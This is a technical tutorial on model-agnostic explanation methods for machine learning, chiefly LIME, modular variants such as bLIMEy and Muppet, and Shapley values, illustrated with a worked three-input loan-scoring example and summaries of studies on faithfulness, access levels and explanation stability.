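# Model-agnostic and modular explanation methods for machine learning models

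## What does a model-agnostic explanation need?

Model-agnostic explanation methods explain what a machine learning model does using only its inputs and outputs. They treat the model as a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a score or a decision. They don't use the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts to fit past examples. They usually work by querying the model, which means sending it an input to see the output. The same method can therefore work for a short formula and for a neural network with billions of weights.

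Often a model-agnostic method is the only option. An applicant rejected by a bank, or a hospital that rents its diagnostic software, can see the model's outputs but not its weights or inner computation. Such a model is called a black box. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) also applies it to models whose internals are "known but uninterpretable by humans", such as a neural network that anyone can download.

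Model-agnostic explanations are post hoc, meaning that they are produced for an existing model, which may not have been designed with explanation in mind. They also differ in scope. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) distinguishes local methods, which explain one prediction or a few similar ones, from global methods, which describe the whole model's behaviour. A global explanation is much harder to give when the model is complex.

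### A loan model with three inputs

A toy model, small enough to check by hand, makes these terms concrete. A bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × income + 0.1 × debt + 0.1 × history + 0.2 × income × debt

and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. Each input is 1 if it is favourable to the applicant and 0 if it is not, so debt = 1 means that debts are low. The last term adds 0.2 only when income and debt are both favourable. With three yes-or-no inputs there are eight possible applicants, two of whom have names.

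| Income | Debt | History | Score | Loan? | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | yes | Ana |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | yes | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | yes | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | no | Ben |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | no | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | no | |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | no | |

A local explanation concerns one row of the table. For example, Ben was refused a loan because of his income, since Ana, who differs from him only in having a favourable income, gets one. A global explanation has to cover the whole table. The decisions are easy to explain this way, because the bank lends exactly when income is favourable. The scores are harder to explain, because low debt adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant with a favourable income but only 0.1 to the score of an applicant without one.

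### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Suppose the bank tells Ana that she got her loan because of her spotless credit history. One query to the model shows that this is false, even though it sounds right and Ana has no reason to doubt it. When her history is set to 0, her score drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and she still gets the loan.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also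 argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

The problem has become more pressing with large language models, which will produce a fluent justification for any answer on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found such justifications persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

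*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. A method that sees only inputs and outputs also cannot distinguish two models that return identical outputs through different internal processes, however many queries it makes. Such a method can at most identify what the output depends on, and its faithfulness should be judged by whether it does so correctly. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think that perfectly faithful explanations are probably unattainable, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or input.

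### Five requirements

A method that explains a model from the outside needs outputs to observe, a way to alter inputs, a vocabulary for describing the input, a form for the explanation, and a measure of how well the explanation agrees with the model.

How much a method can observe depends on who controls the model, as discussed separately below. Altering inputs is harder with real data than in the loan example, where one flips a 0 to a 1, because real features are related to each other. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) notes that mixing values from different people can produce somebody who finished high school before being born, or a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic. The model will return a number for such a person, but it is doubtful that the number is relevant to any real case, since the training data contained nothing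 similar.

The vocabulary matters because models often work on inputs that mean nothing to a reader. A text classifier may receive each word as a list of several hundred numbers, and an image classifier receives pixels. An interpretable representation describes the input in units a person understands, such as whether a word is present or whether a patch of the image is visible. The explanation method must then translate these units back into the kind of input the model accepts. This is fairly simple for text and images, but *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that it can go wrong for tables of figures. If the explanation uses the range "income between 20,000 and 40,000", a query still needs one exact income, and the popular tool LIME picks one at random from that range. Two runs on the same applicant can then give different explanations, and Sokol and colleagues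 trace part of LIME's known instability to this step.

The form of an explanation determines which question it can answer. A list of numbers, one per input, shows how much each input contributed to the decision. A short decision tree gives the conditions for a decision, such as lending if income is favourable. A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have altered the decision. In Ben's case, that change is a better income.

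The remaining requirement is agreement with the original model. When the explanation is itself a small model that can make predictions, Jacovi and Goldberg describe the usual measure, fidelity, as its accuracy in reproducing the original model's decisions. How well an explanation agrees with the model can depend on which output is checked. The rule "lend if income is favourable" matches all eight decisions in the table, so its fidelity is perfect. It reproduces the scores less accurately. Using income alone, its best predictions on average are 0.7 for the four applicants with a good income and 0.3 for the other four, and it misses Ana's score by 0.2.

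### Two senses of "modular"

Because these requirements are separate, a designer can meet each with a different part and swap one part without rebuilding the rest. This is one sense in which an explanation method is modular. Sokol and colleagues apply this idea to surrogate explainers, which fit a simple model to imitate a complex one. They divide the work into choosing an interpretable representation, sampling altered inputs, and generating the explanation. Each step can use any of several algorithms, so LIME is one of many possible combinations.

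The parts can be swapped, but the choice of one affects which others will work. A linear model's weights are comparable only if the inputs share a scale, and sampling in the original units requires a sampler that stays close to the instance being explained. A later tutorial from the same line of work, *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (2022), warns that an off-the-shelf explainer may do poorly on a particular problem for such reasons. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, takes modularity furthest, with interchangeable modules for interpreting data, model and output, an optional post hoc step, and a final step that combines the results. The scheme describes methods for both interpretable models and black boxes, but Zhong states that fitting a method into it does not establish that the method's explanations are faithful.

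"Modular" can also describe the system under study, when somebody explains it one component at a time. Carrillo and colleagues observe that global methods commonly do this because the whole is too complicated to explain at once. But a method that is modular in its own construction may still be unable to explain a system's components separately. Suppose the bank uses a second model to estimate Ben's income from his bank statements instead of asking him for it. Queries to the combined system would show which lines in the statements affect the loan, but not whether the fault lay in the estimate or in the score, unless the bank also disclosed the estimate. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about commercial AI systems in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that an outsider with access only to the whole system cannot study an input or output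 filter separately from the model it guards.

### Levels of access, from stored records to weights

The most limited access is a fixed file of past inputs and outputs, but even this allows some explanation. An outsider who has only Ana's and Ben's records can see that they differ only in income and that their scores differ by 0.5. The outsider cannot see that 0.2 of this difference depends on low debt, because neither Ana nor Ben has high debt. Mase and colleagues worked from such a file for COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. Their method, cohort Shapley, compares a defendant with narrower and narrower groups of similar defendants in the records. It can assign importance to race even though the algorithm did not use race as an input, a property that they want but admit is controversial. The method is clearly useful for finding unfairness,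 but it does not distinguish variables that the output depends on from variables that are only associated with it.

The next level of access lets the user send queries and receive only a label, which is the model's decision. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) considers whether the label from such a loan classifier changes when one value changes and the others stay fixed. In the bank's case, all eight queries would show that income alone determines the decision. This is true at the current threshold, but if the bank raised it to 0.7, debt would matter for people with good incomes, and the original labels give no sign of this.

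Scores reveal the interaction between income and debt. Two more queries, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), return 0.6 and 0.3, so a good income adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant with high debt, compared with 0.5 for one with low debt. Many services return scores by default. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the probability of each possible next word. Casper and colleagues classify even access to those probabilities as grey-box, a middle category for partial access to a model's internals.

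A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to every input at once. At Ana's record, the slopes of the bank's formula are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.1 for history. Finding the same three figures by changing one input at a time takes four queries, including one for Ana's unchanged record, and a model with 100,000 inputs would take 100,001. One can estimate gradients from scores by querying the model repeatedly, but Casper and colleagues call this inefficient when anyone with inside access can get the exact values. Gradients also require a smooth model. In a model built from decision trees, the output moves in steps, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and doesn't show which inputs matter.

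An observer who has the loan model's weights can understand the model by reading five numbers. A large network's weights can't be understood just by reading them, but an observer can use them to trace which internal features drive an output, or train the model further to reveal hidden abilities, neither of which is possible through queries alone.

People who audit AI systems disagree about how much a black-box examination is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least that an auditor should accept, and counts it an advantage that the auditor tests the real system as it would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that the results depend on which inputs the auditor tries, since there are too many to try them all and, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about the rest. Both points seem correct.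 Eight queries cover every possible input to the loan model, so an explanation of it can be complete. With thirty yes-or-no inputs there would be over a billion combinations, and every explanation would rest on a sample. Outsiders seldom get to choose their level of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that even the specialists whom AI companies invite to test their most advanced models often have only black-box access.

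### Explaining from a fixed sample

Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, examined how much can be explained with the least access to a model, when one has only a fixed sample of inputs and outputs and cannot query it. Their work is meant for cases where each run of the model is expensive, privacy or security rules prevent access to it, or the explanation must appear immediately on a user's own device.

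The procedure finds the records in the sample nearest to the case being explained, fits a polynomial to the model's outputs at those records, and calculates how the polynomial changes as each input changes. It uses a polynomial because the nearest records may be some way from the case, where a straight line may fit poorly. A straight line is usually enough for LIME, which can create altered inputs arbitrarily close to the case. Including more records makes the fit more stable, but the added records resemble the case less.

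The main contribution of Ahn and colleagues is to quantify the uncertainty of an explanation built from a limited sample. They use the bootstrap, which means they draw a random part of the neighbourhood, refit the polynomial, record the importance of each input, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results forms the uncertainty interval. They do not claim that such an interval contains the truth 95 per cent of the time, since the polynomial only approximates the model. To measure how often it does, they simulated a deliberately awkward function whose true slopes they knew. The coverage of textbook regression intervals rose little above about 80 per cent, however wide the intervals were, and a Bayesian version of LIME exceeded roughly that level only when its intervals were impractically wide. The bootstrap intervals reached higher coverage. The Bayesian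 method was built for unlimited queries, so the comparison mostly shows that methods designed for that setting perform poorly when queries are limited.

They also ran the procedure on three real datasets. For a model of German credit decisions, with 40 neighbours per applicant, unemployment and loans at other banks were rated important with little uncertainty, while the importance of the loan's amount and duration was less certain. Nobody knows the true importances in these datasets, so the runs illustrate the method but don't test its accuracy.

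Explaining a model from stored predictions alone failed for images and language. A collection of ordinary photographs contains no copies with one region blacked out, which an explanation by regions would need. One could train a copy of the model on the stored records and query the copy instead, but the copy will differ from the original where records are sparse. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which also builds explanations from predictions alone, adds that two models may make the same predictions but work differently inside, so what holds for the copy need not hold for the model that made the decision.

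### The case for leaving the model closed

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, recommended explaining models from the outside, even to people who own the model. The prevailing advice at the time was to use models that a person can read, such as decision trees or short lists of rules. They thought this sacrificed too much accuracy. For judging whether a sentence is favourable, for example, the vocabulary alone is too large for any short set of rules to be accurate. If the explanation is separate from the model, the model can be as complicated as the task demands.

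A model-agnostic approach also allows the form of the explanation to vary. One user may want only the evidence for a prediction, while another wants to know what the model would have predicted from different inputs. Users also differ widely in how much detail they tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user worked through 29,050. A readable model gives everyone the same format, whereas an external explainer can offer several for the same model and can describe the input in words even when the model uses strings of numbers. Later surveys repeat these three kinds of flexibility, in the model, the explanation and the representation.

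Model-agnostic explanations have two practical benefits. If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, its letters to applicants can keep the same layout, and nobody has to learn a new way to read them. A bank choosing between the two models can also explain both in the same terms, which is awkward without a model-agnostic method when one candidate is a list of rules and the other a tree.

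Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that the model-agnostic approach has several limits. A complex model may still be impossible to summarize globally, and local explanations may contradict one another, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, low debt adds 0.3 to Ana's score and 0.1 to Ben's, and both figures are correct. Where an exact explanation is required by law or ethics, a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal. Sometimes a readable model is just as accurate, which leaves little reason to prefer an opaque one. Explanations of a black box are also harder to act on. A user can correct a mistaken rule in a readable model, but feeding corrections back into a black box was mostly an unsolved problem in 2016. Carrillo and colleagues later added that the methods can be slow on complex models and that results vary with the sample of inputs.

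Their closing example shows this trade-off with two classifiers that judge whether the sentence "This is not bad." is positive. One was a logistic regression, which adds up fixed weights for each word. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that here used a numerical summary of the sentence. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, produced a bar chart of words and weights for each classifier. The charts are easy to read and make the classifiers quick to compare. For the LSTM, both "not" and "bad" received positive weights, since only the two together made the sentence positive. But a reader who sees a positive bar for "bad" could easily and wrongly conclude that the word makes a sentence more positive by itself. Ana's score raises the same problem because 0.2 of it comes from income and debt jointly, and a list with one number per input has to assign that 0.2 to one of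 them or split it between them.

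## How does fitting a simple model around one prediction explain it?

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) based LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single input. LIME alters that input in many ways, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them, giving the most weight to the smallest alterations. The formula is called a local surrogate model, and its coefficients, one per feature of the input, are the explanation.

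### The LIME procedure

For example, a classifier might sort newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. LIME takes six steps to explain why the classifier put one post under atheism.

1. It describes the post as a row of switches, one for each distinct word, all of them on.
2. It makes several thousand altered copies by turning off a random selection of switches. The number to turn off is also random, so some copies lose one word and others lose nearly all of them.
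3. It turns each row of switches back into a text without the missing words and queries the classifier, which returns a probability of atheism.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original post.
5. It fits a linear formula, which adds up one coefficient per word, and lets only a handful of words have coefficients other than zero.
6. It reports those coefficients. A positive one means that, near this post, the word's presence raises the probability of atheism.

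For an image, each switch controls a patch of similar pixels, called a superpixel, and LIME greys out the patches whose switches are off.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a newsgroup classifier that correctly classified 94 per cent of held-out posts. The explanation for one post rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either newsgroup's subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. Because each explanation covers only one post, they also proposed SP-LIME, which selects a few representative predictions for a person to examine before deciding whether to trust the whole model.

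The time an explanation takes depends on the number of copies and the time per query. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

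L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, and g can be any member of a family G of simple models, which for LIME are linear formulas. L measures how unfaithful g is to f near x, and Ω measures how complex g is. LIME sets Ω to zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity if it has more, so K caps the length of the explanation. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the formula using only those features.

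The unfaithfulness term is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the altered copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each copy appears in two forms, as a row of switches z′, which g reads, and as a full input z, which f reads. The weight πₓ(z) is the copy's closeness to x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance, such as straight-line distance for images, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A small σ makes the weight fall quickly as copies become less like x. With a very large σ, every copy counts almost equally.

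### Ana's loan, worked in full

Ana, the applicant with everything in her favour, has three switches, so there are eight possible copies and LIME can query them all. We divide a copy's weight by four for each switch turned off, which matches the formula above when D² is the number of switches off and σ is about 0.85. The table compares the bank's scores with two linear fits, one using these weights and one weighting all eight rows equally.

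| Income | Debt | History | Weight | Bank's score | Weighted fit | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.792 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.432 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.532 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.3 | 0.332 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.25 |
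| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.15 |

The weighted fit is

score ≈ 0.072 + 0.46 × income + 0.26 × debt + 0.10 × history

and the equal-weight fit is

score ≈ 0.15 + 0.40 × income + 0.20 × debt + 0.10 × history

The weighted fit is very close to the bank's score for Ana but is off by 0.128 for the two applicants whose income and debt both count against them, who get very little weight in the fit. The equal-weight fit is off by 0.05 on every row.

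The income coefficient is a weighted average of the two true effects of a good income, 0.5 when debts are low and 0.3 when they are high. Rows with low debt have 80 per cent of the weight in the first fit, so the coefficient is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. In the second fit they have half the weight, which gives 0.40. The debt coefficient is averaged in the same way, from true effects of 0.3 and 0.1. History has the same effect on everybody, so its coefficient is 0.10 in both fits.

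### Why the width of the neighbourhood matters

Both fits are calculated correctly from the same bank model. They differ because one describes applicants much like Ana and the other describes all eight applicants. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the coefficients approach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which are the slopes of the bank's formula at Ana's record. When all applicants are weighted equally, the fit splits the 0.2 that income and debt contribute jointly into two halves, as Shapley values also do in this example. A bank that wanted debt to look less important could choose the wider neighbourhood and report 0.20 without falsifying anything.

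A very narrow neighbourhood wastes queries because most copies get almost no weight. If a text has 20 distinct words and the weight is again divided by four for each missing word, a copy with ten words missing has a weight of about one millionth. If LIME made 5,000 copies, only about 250 would have a single word missing, and they would carry roughly three quarters of the total weight. The explanation would rest largely on about a dozen copies per word, so chance would affect it more. Widening the neighbourhood brings more copies into use but averages over texts less like the original. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the width as especially hard to tune when there are many inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues gave no general rule for setting it.

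A linear surrogate can also describe the model poorly whatever the width. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits its own samples and showing the user the result. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For Ana, R² is 0.98 with the closeness weights and 0.95 with equal weights.

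Real models can be harder to approximate. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. He explained 120 of its predictions with LIME, using raw numbers instead of ranges for inputs such as age. The median R² was only 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. Many users would see a bar chart without learning that the formula behind it failed to capture nearly half of the variation in the model's nearby predictions.

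### Taking LIME apart

Some explanations fail because of the surrogate's inputs, not its linear formula. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. Greying out patches can't reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the remaining patches are still sepia. Fitting a better formula to the same inputs would not help, since they record only which patches are greyed out.

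bLIMEy, whose name stands for "build LIME yourself", separates such problems by its three steps of representation, sampling and explanation. Sokol and colleagues put the weighting and the choice of features in the explanation step, along with the surrogate itself. LIME's choice of algorithm for each step limits what the others can do.

Ben's refusal shows how the representation limits the sampling. His income is unfavourable, so his income switch is already off. A sampler that only turns switches off would never generate an applicant with a better income, so it could not reveal the reason for his refusal. LIME's version for tables avoids this by defining a switch as on when the altered applicant has the same value as Ben. Fitting the eight rows again with the same weighting gives coefficients of −0.46 for having Ben's income, 0.14 for his low debt and 0.10 for his history. The coefficient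 for low debt is much smaller than it was for Ana, which is correct because low debt helps less when income is poor.

LIME divides numbers in tables into ranges by default, which adds the randomness described earlier. The switch for a number is on whenever the altered value falls in the same range as the original, and LIME draws the altered value from a bell curve fitted to the data in its range and cut off at the edges. Switches for words and patches add no such randomness, since turning off the word "not" gives exactly one altered text, and greying out a patch gives exactly one altered image.

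Suppose the bank counts an income above 30,000 as favourable, and LIME uses a range from 20,000 to 40,000. Two altered copies of Ana could have all three switches on, one with an income of 35,000 and the other with 25,000. The first scores 0.9 and the second 0.4. The surrogate's inputs are identical for both copies, so it cannot account for the difference in scores. Querying every combination of switches removed all randomness from Ana's earlier explanation, but it would not do so here.

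Sokol and colleagues recommend sampling in the original units first and then assigning the values to ranges, so nobody has to invent a value. This can't work for text or images, where random changes to single characters or pixels would be meaningless. Even for tables, LIME's own sampler for raw numbers is poorly suited to this approach, because it spreads samples according to the variation in the whole dataset instead of keeping them near the case. The sample must also contain noticeably different outputs, because if every altered applicant received the same score, all the coefficients would be zero.

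Sokol and colleagues compared samplers on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. They trained a random forest to identify the species, then used each sampler to draw 150 points around a chosen flower. Some samplers had trouble reaching the nearest boundary between species when the flower lay far from it, so the choice of sampler can determine whether the sample includes a boundary for the surrogate to explain. The samples also contained many more points from some species than from others, and the surrogate's training has to account for this imbalance. The comparison relied on plots of one small dataset, so it doesn't establish which sampler is generally best.

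Altering categorical features can also create unrealistic examples. A random forest may receive occupation as yes-or-no columns, one per job. Patel notes that if LIME alters those columns separately, it can create people with two occupations or none. He gave LIME a single occupation column so that it replaced one job with another. LIME still chose the new job regardless of the person's education or age.

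The choice of surrogate determines what kind of explanation is possible. Sokol and colleagues compared a linear surrogate with a small decision tree on the "two moons" dataset, in which red and blue points form interlocking crescents. The linear surrogate gave the horizontal position an importance of −1.10 and the vertical position 0.69, but Sokol and colleagues say these numbers have no particular meaning without an interpretable representation. It also put part of the red crescent on the blue side. The tree followed the boundary much more closely and produced a usable rule, which predicts blue if the horizontal position is at most 0.265 or the vertical position is above 0.609. The tree found these ranges during fitting, so nobody had to choose them beforehand. Sokol and colleagues selected the point carefully to make the contrast clear, so the example is weak evidence of how often a tree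 would do better.

### How much do the explanations vary?

When LIME makes few queries, its explanation can depend heavily on which samples it draws, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought it "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. Suppose LIME draws only four of Ana's eight rows, just enough to determine a linear formula. If they are Ana's own row and the three with exactly one switch off, the income coefficient is 0.5. Replacing the row in which only income is off with the one in which both income and debt are off changes the coefficient to 0.3. Both formulas fit their four rows perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

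Researchers measure this by running LIME repeatedly on the same input with the same settings and comparing the feature rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs, which is 1 if every run ranks the features identically. With 5,000 samples per explanation, Patel found a median rank correlation of 0.944 between two runs of LIME. The three most important features were typically the same each time, so someone who only wanted those would usually not have noticed a difference.

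The sizes of the coefficients were less dependable. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range before the model received it, and measured how the explanations changed. With five or ten ranges, LIME's coefficient for age changed no more than it did when he reran LIME on the original data, so comparing two single runs could not have distinguished the change in the data from chance. R² could not be used to detect such changes either, since its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545. The median rose to about 0.62 when Patel turned LIME's own ranges back on, but this improved the fit by changing what LIME was explaining.

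KernelSHAP, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values, was about five times steadier than LIME in Patel's experiment, with a median rank correlation of 0.997. But it evaluated the model 60,000 times, averaging the output over 40 background records for each of its 1,500 samples, while LIME used only 5,000 evaluations. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so twelve times as many evaluations would make LIME about three and a half times steadier. Much of the gap may come from this difference in the number of evaluations.

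Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, gave LIME and SHAP the same number of samples and the same background data. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, and counted how many of the top-ranked features could be ordered reliably before their scores overlapped too much. For random forests, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's in every case from two datasets, in 96 per cent of cases from the third and in 74 per cent from the fourth. LIME still did far better than random scores. A short reliable ranking can also occur because features have nearly equal importance, which makes them hard for any noisy method to order. When Conti and colleagues packed more features into the same range of true importance, the reliable part of the ranking shrank.

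*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images, with the patches held fixed. Agreement on the ranking of the ten most important patches averaged 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. Two variants that altered the patches differently scored 0.852 and 0.723, so stability depends partly on what replaces the hidden patch.

LIME's explanations seem to become less stable as inputs get longer. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied LIME to models that make predictions from the recorded steps of a process. For a neural network, stability fell clearly as the records grew longer, with a correlation of −0.66 across datasets. For a model built from decision trees, the correlation was only −0.16, too weak to support much of a conclusion. A decline would make sense because more steps mean more combinations of switches, so the same number of samples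 covers a smaller share of them.

All these studies repeat the runs with the neighbourhood fixed, so they can't detect the uncertainty in Ana's explanation. Her two fits used every possible row, so each would come out the same however often LIME ran, yet the coefficient for income was 0.46 in one and 0.40 in the other. An explanation can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on a setting the user never saw. Sokol and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, the number that determines which samples the computer draws, as the only way to guarantee the same explanation twice. However, another seed could have given a different explanation.

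### What modularity gains, and what it asks of the user

Because the parts are separate, the bank can fix a faulty one without replacing the rest. If invented incomes make an explanation unstable, the bank can change the order of sampling and keep the linear surrogate. If the linear surrogate fits badly, the bank can reuse the same samples to try a tree. Separate parts also save developers work. Muppet, a software library that Ferré, Bachchar and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper, extends this modular approach beyond surrogate models to perturbation methods in general, which alter an input and observe the output.

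The *MUPPET XAI* page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, describes four blocks. Exploration generates the masks, which specify what to alter. Perturbation applies them to the input. Attribution scores each altered input by comparing the model's outputs. Aggregation combines those scores into an explanation. The existing methods RISE and RELAX differ only in the attribution block. RISE explains how a model classifies an image, while RELAX explains the list of numbers with which a model summarizes an image. Once RISE existed in Muppet, Muppet's developers could therefore add RELAX by writing one component instead of four.

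Researchers can also use the four blocks to test which part of a method matters. Published methods often differ from each other in several parts, so comparing two of them can't show which difference affected the results. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) started with RISE and varied the masks, the way the image was divided into segments, the smoothing and the calculation of scores. They concluded that segmentation and smoothing affected the quality of image explanations more than the choice of method did. If that holds more widely, a user who chooses carefully between LIME and a rival but accepts the default segmentation is focusing on the less important choice.

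Someone has to make all these choices, though. The training materials in *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* offer two ways to build ranges, two samplers and two kinds of surrogate for tables, which already allows eight explainers. Varying the neighbourhood width, the number of samples and the length of the explanation creates many more. According to the materials, users should test each block separately and then the finished combination, and surrogates are diagnostic tools that become explainers only when users understand their properties. It is reasonable to expect this of a bank's analysts, but Ana and Ben would receive only the finished list of numbers. The bank would need to tell them at least the neighbourhood, the fit and the variation between runs.

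Software can partly automate the choice of explanation method. *PnPXAI* (2025) describes a recommender that looks up the data type and model architecture in a table and returns the methods that apply to both. For a network that answers questions about images, it suggests nine methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. The table rules out methods that could not run on the model, but it does not set LIME's neighbourhood width or choose the image patches.

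## What can be learned by removing or changing inputs?

LIME gave Ana's income a coefficient of 0.46 or 0.40, depending on how much weight it put on applicants unlike her, and it has no rule for choosing that weight. Shapley values don't require this choice. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. When they are used to explain a model, the inputs are the members and the model's score is the proceeds.

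### The Shapley value

An applicant with every input at 0 scores 0.2. Switching the inputs to Ana's values one at a time brings the score to 0.9. How much each input adds depends on the order in which they are switched. Income adds 0.3 if it is switched before debt and 0.5 if it is switched after. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds | History adds |
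|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Income, history, debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| History, income, debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Debt, income, history | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Debt, history, income | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| History, debt, income | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The averages sum to 0.7, which is Ana's score minus the starting score of 0.2. Income and debt each get half of the 0.2 they contribute jointly.

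The general formula groups together the orders that give the same contribution:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't include input i. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have Ana's values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For income, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains only debt or only history, and 1/3 when S contains both. The value is therefore 0.3/3 + 0.5/6 + 0.3/6 + 0.5/3 = 0.4.

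Shapley values are the only way to divide the total that has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values sum to the difference between the prediction and the starting score.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always contribute equally get equal values.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the output gets 0.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's value is the sum of its values for those two.

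Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extended this result to a wider family of explanations that includes LIME's, in which each explanation is a sum of one number per input. They showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The sum must equal the model's output for the case being explained, a missing input must get 0, and an input's number must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They called these numbers SHAP values. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee that the conditions hold. For example, the weighted fit in the previous section gave Ana 0.892 instead of her actual score of 0.9, which violates the first condition.

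### How KernelSHAP estimates the values

The formula needs the model's output for every subset of the inputs. There are 2^d subsets, so each extra input doubles the number of outputs needed. One remedy is to draw some orders at random and average the contributions in those. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, instead estimates all the values at once with a regression:

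1. It draws a sample of subsets of the inputs.
2. For each subset, it keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in the subset and fills in the rest from other records.
3. It queries the model on the filled-in records and averages the outputs.
4. It fits a linear formula to these averages, with one coefficient per input. The formula must reproduce exactly both the starting score and the applicant's own score.
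5. It reports the coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values.

This closely resembles LIME, and the main difference is in the weights. KernelSHAP weights a subset S by

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

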